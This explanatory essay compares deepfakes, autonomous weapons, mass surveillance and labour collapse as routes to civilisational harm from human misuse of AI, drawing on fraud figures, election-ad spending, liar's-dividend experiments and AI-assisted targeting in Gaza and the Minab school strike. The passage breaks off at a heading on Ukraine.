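# Deepfakes, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and labour collapse: which could cause civilisational harm first

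## The four pathways and what would count as civilisational harm

People could use artificial intelligence in ways that damage a whole civilisation, even if no AI system escapes human control. Much of the debate about how this could happen concerns four pathways: deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings; autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets; mass surveillance; and labour collapse, in which most people can no longer live by paid work. Each pathway is a chain of steps from an AI capability, through its use, to harm on the scale of a society. People disagree about which pathway would cause such harm first, and some doubt that the four are separate.

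Civilisational harm disables the institutions a society depends on, or kills so many people that the society could not readily recover. A pathway's threshold is the level at which its harm counts as civilisational. Writers on AI risk have usually placed these pathways well below their thresholds. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists all four among the "social risks" it gathers from earlier work. Writers have usually separated such risks from existential ones because their effects seem local or recoverable. Much of the dispute about which pathway would reach its threshold first is about whether that separation is justified.

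### Four definitions, and what people confuse them with

A deepfake is image, sound or video that AI has made or altered so that it passes for a record of a real person or event. Misinformation is false or misleading information in any medium. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. A false typed rumour and a genuine photograph of one war captioned as another are both misinformation, but neither is a deepfake. An AI clone of someone's voice reading a letter that person really wrote would be a deepfake with true content, if listeners took it for a recording of that person.

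The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the EU's AI Act draw this line by splitting the legal definition of a deepfake into four tests, all of which must be met. The content must appreciably resemble something; that something must exist; it must be a person, object, place, entity or event; and the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The second test covers anything that could plausibly have existed, so an invented but realistic bystander qualifies, but an elephant driving a car does not. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone. AI-written text falls under a separate labelling duty. This matters for judging which pathway could cause civilisational harm first, because much of what people fear from automated propaganda is text, and evidence about floods of fake articles can't be used to support claims about deepfakes.

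An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that target selection separates these weapons from decision-support software, which informs people who then choose, and from weapons that only deliver force against a target someone picked in advance. A missile that steers itself to a building an officer chose is not autonomous in this sense, even if its guidance is sophisticated. Nor is a remotely piloted drone whose operator decides on targets and force.

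Older machines can also count as autonomous weapons. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that a crew can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, learns in advance what types of target look like and matches them against its camera's view, so it does more of the identification itself. But the Harpy's signal matching takes no machine learning, and A News notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

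Governments have come close to a common definition of autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980, agreed on its basic elements, the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported. An earlier draft from the expert group that negotiated it, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. Just before the adoption the group's chair made two clarifications, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The second was that soldiers who single out a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves, but if they specify only a category, such as tanks, they have left the choice to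 the machine. The first clarification makes the definition broad, so a count of autonomous weapons in service will be larger than the count of attacks that no human approved, and only the count of attacks measures what most people are afraid of.

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of whole populations rather than named suspects. It differs from targeted surveillance mainly in when suspects are identified. A detective with a warrant starts from a suspect and then collects data, whereas mass surveillance collects data on everybody and identifies suspects afterwards. The number of people monitored is a poor test on its own, because ten thousand separate warrants are still targeted surveillance, while one camera that classifies every passer-by is mass surveillance on a small scale. The European Commission gives a similar example of an exhibition room where a system sorts visitors into age groups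 from images of their faces, with a notice at the door. Hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. Coverage makes surveillance "mass", but whether it does harm depends on who holds the results and what they may do with them.

Labour collapse is a lasting fall in the demand for human work so large that most people can no longer live by wages. In ordinary displacement, which has gone on for two centuries, machines take over a task, the people who did it lose their jobs, and demand for work grows elsewhere. Around 1900 roughly two in five American workers farmed, and a century later about one in fifty did, but the shift did not end in mass unemployment. Displacement on that scale can ruin individuals and whole towns, but it becomes collapse only if demand for human work fails to grow elsewhere.

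Labour collapse is hard to detect. Layoffs alone cannot show it, since displacement also causes them, and employment figures can miss it because people may keep jobs that no longer pay enough to live on. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, is a better indicator, but it can fall while wages rise if total income rises faster.

### Five steps from capability to collapse

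Much confusion about the four comes from treating evidence of one stage as evidence of the next. A ladder with five steps keeps the stages apart:

1. **Capability.** Someone has shown that the technology works.
2. **Use.** People rely on it outside tests and demonstrations.
3. **Measured harm.** Somebody has counted victims, losses or deaths and traced them to it.
4. **Society-wide harm.** The damage changes how people live, vote or work across a whole country, including people who never touch the technology.
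5. **Civilisational harm.** The damage crosses the threshold.

Autonomous weapons show how hard it can be to establish even the lower steps. The Express Tribune, in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets themselves, and the Harpy and the SPICE-250 are both deployed, which is enough to establish the second step. The third is much harder to establish. bdnews24 (2026) lists Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf as places where AI-assisted weapons have been used in combat, but it calls those weapons semi-autonomous. Public information often does not reveal how far a human took part in a given attack, so nobody can say how many people were killed by weapons that selected their own targets.

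The evidence on deepfakes is stronger at the third step, since victims of fraud can report what they lost. This does not mean deepfakes are the most likely to cause civilisational harm first, because the gaps between steps differ in size between pathways. A war could move autonomous weapons from the second step to the fifth within months, whereas a collapse of paid work would show up in payroll and tax figures over several years, so people could see it coming.

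### How much harm is "catastrophic"?

The fifth step requires a scale for measuring harm, and the most detailed one for AI comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The team ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. To let the experts compare very different dangers, the team defined five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and described each level separately for ten kinds of harm. Each of the four pathways would most naturally reach the catastrophic level through a different kind of harm.

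| Pathway | Kind of harm | "Severe" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Toxic or malicious content | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalisation, unrest | Breakdown of society, up to a global breakdown of truth and trust |
| Autonomous weapons | Physical harm | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Mass surveillance | Privacy | From a breach affecting over 1 million people to widespread surveillance and the collapse of privacy in a society | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |
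| Labour collapse | Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | Economic collapse, from $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Comparing which pathway could cause civilisational harm first is fair only if these entries describe equally severe harms. Otherwise, the pathway with the lowest threshold will tend to come first for that reason alone.

Saeri and colleagues doubt that the catastrophic entries in their scale's different columns are equally severe. In the democratic norms column, where surveillance could also cause harm, the catastrophic entry is global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. They suggest that lock-in might belong beside more than 100 million deaths rather than more than 1 million, which would mean the scale understates its severity by a factor of 100. In the money column, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion until pilot testing showed that some AI risks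 already cause more damage than that in a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two.

Even the raised floor is low. A hundred billion dollars is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year, which nobody would call economic collapse if the words did not stand next to the number. A rough conversion shows the mismatch with the column for deaths. US transport regulators have valued a statistical life at over $10 million. At that price a million deaths come to more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial floor, and the floor itself is worth fewer than 10,000 deaths, which the scale would rate as merely severe. (Using a tenth of the American figure, to allow for poorer countries, still leaves a tenfold gap.)

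This column can also understate the harm from labour collapse. If machines take over most work, output may well grow, with the income going to the machines' owners. Most people could then have no livelihood even though the society as a whole recorded no financial loss, and none of the ten columns covers livelihoods as such. The scale therefore sets too low a bar for financial losses and barely measures the loss of livelihoods, which matters most on this pathway.

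The deaths column comes closer to measuring what it is meant to measure, but a million deaths would not end a civilisation either. The Covid-19 pandemic killed several times that many by even the lowest count, and most countries' institutions survived. By contrast, institutions are already disabled if the public cannot establish facts or the state watches everyone all the time. Two of the four anchors are therefore at about the level of civilisational harm, and the other two start well below it.

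A fairer comparison applies the same test to each pathway, which is whether institutions fail or losses are too great to recover from readily. Deepfakes would meet this test if courts, elections and the press could no longer settle what happened. Autonomous weapons would meet it if they killed or terrorised on a scale that left states unable to govern. Surveillance would meet it if nobody could organise against the rulers, so that whatever used to check them stopped working. Labour collapse would meet it if most people could not live by wages and no other income had taken their place. The lack of numerical thresholds is a real drawback, but using a number that meant something different for each pathway would be worse.

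Two other scales are in common use, and each would change the comparison. One measures harm by the number of deaths. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute published separate forecasts for a global catastrophe and for human extinction. Saeri and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophe in the tournament behind those forecasts at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, whereas their own is 1 million. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the people then alive, so it would fall short of the tournament's threshold. Of the four pathways, only autonomous weapons kill directly, so on this scale the other three count only if they lead to war, famine or state killing.

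The remaining scale, existential catastrophe, concerns humanity's future. Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader definition that covers all intelligent life that began on Earth.) A worldwide surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. A war that killed 800 million people would not qualify if humanity later recovered.

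Ord also holds that an existential catastrophe must be one decisive event, which would rule out slow erosion almost by definition. Kasirzadeh rejects this condition and argues for accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until some shock, perhaps a modest one, brings it down. Fake videos and falling wages are therefore places to start looking for existential danger on Kasirzadeh's view, though Ord's condition gives little reason to look there.

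### Three meanings of "first"

"First" can mean first to do any harm. Some of the pathways have already hurt people, so in that sense only the dates are in dispute. It can also mean first to cross the threshold for civilisational harm, which is the strict reading of the question. Or it can mean first to reach lock-in, the point at which the people living under a state of affairs can no longer undo it.

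Lock-in and harm can come in either order. A government that has finished building its cameras, registers and informant software may have ended any chance of organised opposition years before it turns the system on most of its citizens. A war fought with autonomous weapons might instead cause great harm without lock-in, wrecking several states that then rebuild within a generation. For anyone who wants to prevent the damage, the date of lock-in matters more, because prevention is impossible after it, even if little has gone wrong by then.

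The rival answers rely on different meanings, which is partly why their supporters misunderstand each other. Those who put deepfakes first point to tools that are cheap and already widespread, and to the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Supporters of the case for autonomous weapons argue that no other pathway can kill so many people so quickly. Surveillance has its strongest claim under the third meaning, because it can stop the people who would reverse it. Those who put labour collapse first argue that every employer has an incentive to automate, and that none has an incentive to stop on its own. A fifth answer, close to Kasirzadeh's, is that the four are one process, so no single pathway can be said to come first. The sixth is that none of them will cause civilisational harm, because societies will notice lesser damage and adapt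 before it becomes that severe.

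## The case that deepfakes come first

People who warn about deepfakes usually say that deepfakes are already causing harm, which is a weaker claim than that they will be the first to cause civilisational harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, counts criminal misuse and damage to the integrity of information among the most pressing risks of advanced AI, because both have already hurt people while effects on employment are still building up. That puts deepfakes ahead of labour collapse for now. The report leaves out military AI, so it does not support a comparison with autonomous weapons.

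The World Economic Forum has come closer to saying that deepfakes come first. In 2024 it treated misinformation as one of the most severe short-term global risks, according to *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026). However, misinformation also includes written rumours, and a severe risk can fall far short of civilisational harm. Other warnings are about elections. In late 2025 Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said that people had "only seen the tip of the iceberg" and that anyone who thought the danger had passed "needs to wake up", according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

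The argument that deepfakes come first requires a chain of further steps. AI makes it almost free to fabricate convincing recordings. Criminals use them to rob and humiliate people, and campaigns use them to show political events that never happened. Once everybody knows that recordings can be fake, guilty people can dismiss genuine ones, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Eventually the public can't settle what happened, and courts, elections and the press stop working. This could happen quickly because it needs only software that anyone can already use, whereas the other pathways depend on arms purchases, state programmes or the decisions of millions of employers. There is good evidence for the early steps but much less for the last, on which the whole case depends.

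### Fraud

In 2025 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses to cyber-enabled crime, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. Investigators can link very little of that money to deepfakes. Victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints, which accounted for $893 million, or about 4 per cent of the total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That 4 per cent includes scams in which AI only wrote the messages. The largest part, $632 million, came from investment fraud, where criminals used fake celebrity endorsements but also chatbots that held thousands of personal conversations at once.

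Only two of the smaller categories depend mainly on deepfakes. In "distress scams", scammers clone a relative's voice to beg for money, and victims lost just over $5 million. Fake job interviews, in which applicants disguise their faces or voices, cost about $13 million. Known losses to deepfakes are therefore between $18 million and $893 million, or between 0.1 and 4 per cent of the total.

AI's true share is probably higher, since victims can report only what they noticed. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 per cent did not even know they were being scammed. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for under-reporting and estimated that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The AI figure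 is again about 4 per cent of the total, and it is almost exactly seven times the FBI's $893 million, the same factor that separates the two totals. If the federation simply scaled up the FBI's figures, its estimate is not independent evidence of AI's share.

Deepfakes also can't explain much of the doubling in losses since 2022, a rise of more than $10 billion. Even if all $893 million came from deepfakes, and deepfake losses were zero in 2022, that would be less than a tenth of the rise.

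Forecasters expect the losses to keep growing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted that May and June, the median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many respondents named AI-enabled deception, including deepfakes, as a main cause. Losses grew by about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, and reaching $70 billion by 2031 would take growth of only 22 per cent a year, so the typical expert expects growth to slow a little even if AI advances quickly. Losses of $70 billion would be heavy, but they equal about a quarter of 1 per cent of what the American economy now produces in a year, and the country's institutions could bear them.

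Fraud may matter more for its effect on everyday trust. SecureWorld warns companies that a familiar voice on a call-back no longer proves who is speaking, and recommends stricter identity checks. People lose something real if they can't rely on a colleague's voice. Still, although it loses time and money, a company can find out whether its finance chief really asked for a transfer by confirming the order through a separate channel.

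### Sexual images

Sexual deepfakes have hurt far more people than the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI would suggest. HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026) describes a survey of more than 7,200 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia by researchers led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Australia. About 7 per cent said they had experienced some form of AI-generated image abuse since turning 18. Of these victims, 87 per cent said it had harmed their health, relationships, career or finances. Men reported abuse more than twice as often as women, but women suffered more from it, with 42 per cent of female victims fearing for their safety, against 18 per cent of male victims.

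Children are victims too. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries, that was one child in 25. UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled the answers up to the population.

One widely available tool, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, can produce such images very quickly. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the images Grok posted on the social network X over a few days in the new year sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number at about 3 million for men, women and children together. Its definition was broad and included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million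 sexualised images in eleven days*.

Trends over time are harder to interpret. Technology companies sent about 4,700 reports of AI-related child exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to UA.News' *Reports of AI-related child sexual exploitation rise by more than 8,400%* (2026). Debi Fry of Childlight, the Edinburgh institute that compiled the figures, said better detection and reporting may explain part of the increase. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, which uses human assessors, has recorded slower growth. It identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025.

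On the ladder from capability to collapse, this is clearly measured harm, and it may already be society-wide. In some of the countries UNICEF studied, up to two thirds of children worry that somebody could make such an image, so the technology affects many who have never been victims. But it is poor evidence for the remaining steps to collapse. A fake nude can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, and the number of these images could grow a hundredfold without making it harder to establish who won an election.

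### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in the country to use AI video on a large scale. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). In early September, the count had been at least $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Spending grew partly because AI video is cheaper to make. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, said that a scene that once cost about $2 million to film can be generated with AI for about $200,000 (IBTimes UK, *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms*, 2026).

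Some of the ads invented events. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, saying things he never said. Others were closer to cartoons, such as one that put El-Sayed and other Democrats in bronze armour inside a Trojan horse. That ad fails the European Commission's test for a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for a record of a real event. The $187 million covers both kinds of AI ad, so the amount spent on deepfakes was smaller.

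The ads seem to have changed little. Sponsors spent more than 90 per cent of the money supporting Republicans, many of whom lost, and Talarico won. Strategists from both parties said the AI ads had not been memorable or decisive, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The fakes that voters came across in 2024 also had limited impact, including a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home in the presidential primary, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

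But strategists' impressions are weak evidence. Republicans lost at every level of the ballot in 2026, so a candidate could easily have gained a point or two from AI ads and still lost. Measuring the effect would require showing the ads in some randomly chosen districts and withholding them in others. Still, a very large increase in fabricated video did not visibly decide the elections, which is some evidence against the idea that fakes overwhelm voters as soon as they are cheap to make.

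### Detection and persuasion

Before the vote, some strategists and experts had thought that the ads were working. The Express Tribune (2026) reported their view along with an article from 2025 in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, whose researchers found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). (Pew asked people to rate themselves, which is not a test of how well they do.)

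KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that researchers at Utah Valley University found deepfakes can sway opinion as effectively as real media. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments.

These findings are easier to reconcile with the midterms than they seem. The experiments show that a single fake is as persuasive as a single real message, but one school of political scientists holds that ordinary campaign messages have minimal effects on voters. If that is right, a fake that works as well as a real ad also changes very few votes.

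AI's advantage is more likely to lie in volume and personal attention. The fraudsters who kept up thousands of conversations built trust over weeks or months before they took any money. A party or a foreign government could run social media accounts in the same way and give each voter a patient, sympathetic correspondent. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, expects something milder in the next election cycle, with AI ads aimed at individuals based on their online behaviour. Fraud shows that one group can manage thousands of convincing conversations, but it doesn't show that those conversations could change someone's politics, which is a different task from winning a lonely investor's confidence. Most of this would also be text, so it would involve deepfakes only if the accounts used fabricated faces or voices.

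### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend requires only that people know fakes exist. The largest test, *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In the main experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. The false claim either cast general doubt, on the lines that nobody can know what is true these days, or blamed political opponents for a smear. The researchers then measured support for the politician.

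False denials worked against text stories but mostly failed against video. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read the story without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false denial.

Grohmann and colleagues suspected that this reassuring result was out of date. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of an American state politician slurring their words, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Each participant saw one of two politicians, then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale.

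| Experiment | Genuine evidence | False claim compared with | Gain for the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | Text | No response | 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations |
| Same | Video | No response | None detected |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Text | No response | 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations |
| Same | Video | No response | 0.14 standard deviations when blaming opponents; none detected when casting general doubt |
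| Grohmann and colleagues, early 2024 | Video | Apology | 1.2 points out of 7 |

Video may be losing its protection as people get used to deepfakes, but the table doesn't establish that trend. Schiff and colleagues found some support for it, since the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent to 8 per cent between their two video experiments. They also offer other explanations, such as the partisan mood just after the 2022 elections. The German result is not comparable, because a politician who apologises for being drunk has confessed. Much of the gap could come from the confession lowering one group's ratings, but the study can't measure that effect without a group that saw no response.

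In the German data, participants also rated whether someone had manipulated the video, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. The video was real, but even after participants read an apology that should have removed any doubt, the average rating for one of the two politicians was 4.09. The choice of footage may have added to the doubt, because slurred speech is easy to fake by slowing a recording down. Even so, failure to believe genuine video would be expected if deepfakes were eroding shared facts, and tests of whether people can spot fakes don't measure it.

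Other results from both experiments count against the case. If the dividend came from confusion about the facts, false claims should work by making people doubt the evidence. But Schiff and colleagues found no consistent drop in belief in the scandal. In the German experiment, doubt about the video accounted for about 0.2 points of the 1.2-point gain. The rest came from something else, perhaps loyalty or respect for a politician who fights back. Voters who support the politician despite knowing the tape is real are bad for accountability, but they still know what happened. False claims also didn't lower trust in the media, apart from occasional exceptions in the American experiments.

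### Labels and proof of origin

Lawmakers have mostly responded with labels and bans. By April 2026, 31 American states had laws on political deepfakes, according to KSL. Many apply only close to a vote. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, as PolitiFact explains, so groups there could release them freely in the spring. No general federal law requires political ads to disclose AI use, and only 27 per cent of the AI ads the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October disclosed it. The El-Sayed ad with the cards carried a disclosure and still aired.

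AI labels can also do damage. Researchers for a foundation linked to American political consultants put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos, and voters became significantly more distrustful of the labelled videos, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. If disclaimers lower trust in genuine recordings too, careless or malicious labelling helps liars discredit real footage.

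Provenance standards take the opposite approach and help honest people prove that a recording is genuine. Under C2PA, the best known, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. This could in principle shrink the liar's dividend, since a politician would find it hard to dismiss a video with an intact record from the camera. But a screenshot can lose the record, and some sites strip it from uploaded files. And as long as many genuine recordings have no record, a missing one doesn't show whether a video is real or fake, so a politician filmed by a bystander on an ordinary phone can still call the video fake.

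### From many deceptions to no shared facts

If all these defences failed and recordings became worthless as evidence, courts, election officials and newspapers would still have witnesses, documents and physical traces, which they relied on before the camera existed. Many people would suffer, especially those whose only evidence against a violent police officer or employer is a phone video. But institutions would collapse only if people also stopped believing the witnesses, the documents and the officials who check them. Earlier predictions of an information collapse have not come true, and the experiments do not show that falsely dismissing recordings as deepfakes has this wider effect.

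But deepfakes could do damage that doesn't show up in votes or in a ten-minute experiment. Schiff and colleagues quote the writer Oscar Schwartz's fear that people "will come to regard everything as deception". Voters could pick the same winners as before while trusting the evidence about them less each year, and a survey that tests one false claim can't measure the effect of thousands over a decade. In the German experiment, people who mistook the genuine video for a fake also tended to trust the media less, although their distrust may have come first.

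Polls show that many Americans are anxious about deepfakes and other AI-generated content, and liars can exploit that anxiety. About 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, KPBS reported, and 85 per cent had expected AI-generated political content to spread misleading information, according to Gettysburg Connection. Yet many people who worry about misleading content in general still believe the particular things they see.

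The reply is reasonable, but it explains why the evidence is missing without supplying any. Better evidence would be politicians surviving videos that would have ended their careers ten years earlier, or juries regularly rejecting genuine recordings. A losing candidate who persuaded most of the country that footage of the vote count was fabricated would be stronger evidence still.

The closest thing to an example comes from Gabon, where the government released a video to show the president was in good health. Opponents alleged that it was a deepfake, and the allegation helped spur a failed military coup. Schiff and colleagues call this one of the most concerning political cases up to the time they wrote. But people in Gabon already had reason to wonder whether the president was fit to rule.

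A deepfake could also do great harm by deceiving the right people for an hour, even if the public still agreed on basic facts. People have already circulated fake evidence of a bombing at the Pentagon and fake videos of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, including one that showed him calling for surrender to Russia. Journalists and officials can expose such fakes quickly, but a commander who believes that an attack is under way may have only minutes to respond. This is probably the fastest route from a deepfake to mass death, though weapons would cause the deaths, and only if armed forces acted before anyone had checked whether the attack was real.

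## The case that autonomous weapons come first

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons focuses on the weapons that would kill people, whether a deepfake or something else triggers them. Its best-known scientific supporter is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who set out the argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, makes the case in more legal terms in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

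Neither Russell nor the ICRC claims that autonomous weapons will cause civilisational harm before any other use of AI. Russell expects them to become weapons of mass destruction, and the ICRC warns that they will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them widely. The closest thing to a ranking comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked forecasters how AI might cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Deepfakes, surveillance and job losses were not among the main answers. This puts weapons ahead of the other three, but the question favours weapons because it is about sudden deaths and damage, and 50 deaths is far below civilisational harm.

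### From advice to choice

An army can hand the choice of targets to machines in small steps. At first, software searches satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence for possible targets, and analysts look into each one before anybody decides to attack. As the software improves, it finds more possible targets than analysts can examine, and the officers who approve them have less time for each. The officers still formally make the decision, but in practice they rely on the software being right. The weapon becomes autonomous only in the last step, when nobody approves the individual attack.

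Armies have reasons to take each step. Approving targets faster lets an army strike before the enemy can move, and a weapon that needs no operator keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. An army that keeps a slow human check also has to worry that its enemy has dropped its own.

The war in Gaza shows how cursory human approval of targets can become. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, algorithmic systems generated kill lists of up to 37,000 targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from unnamed intelligence officers, that people often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. If the list reached 37,000 and that error rate is right, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently.

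If an officer approves nearly everything after 20 seconds, removing the officer would change few attacks. That may be why CIVICUS Lens presents the Gaza lists as an example of autonomous weapons, although by the usual definition they are advice to officers. The distinction still matters for harm on the largest scale, because an army whose officers approve every attack needs more officers as it makes more attacks, and officers can refuse, complain or talk to journalists, as these officers did.

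### Iran and the school at Minab

The largest known use of AI-supported targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders find and attack targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that American and allied forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

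One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. (O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children.) The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. A wall separated it from the compound by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

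Nearly everything known about how the mistake happened comes from officials who spoke anonymously about the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said the investigation had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff they intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release it. In their published conclusions, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the American failure to check the target "went beyond negligence".

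People disagree about how much AI was to blame. The officials said that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for tasks that included assessing intelligence and planning strikes. Anthropic has refused to license Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

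Nothing published so far shows that software chose the school on its own, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. People approved the target, and a Tomahawk flies to the place its crew has set. Old intelligence has also caused such disasters without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers using outdated maps mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency.

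Staff cuts may have mattered as much as software. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. AI might have saved the school if somebody had asked for that feature earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

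Still, speed made the old mistake harder to catch. A planner with a week to review 50 targets might have looked at a recent image of the site, which had a football pitch. Minab is good evidence that AI can turn human approval into a formality, but it provides little evidence about what happens when armies drop approval altogether.

### Autonomy in Ukraine

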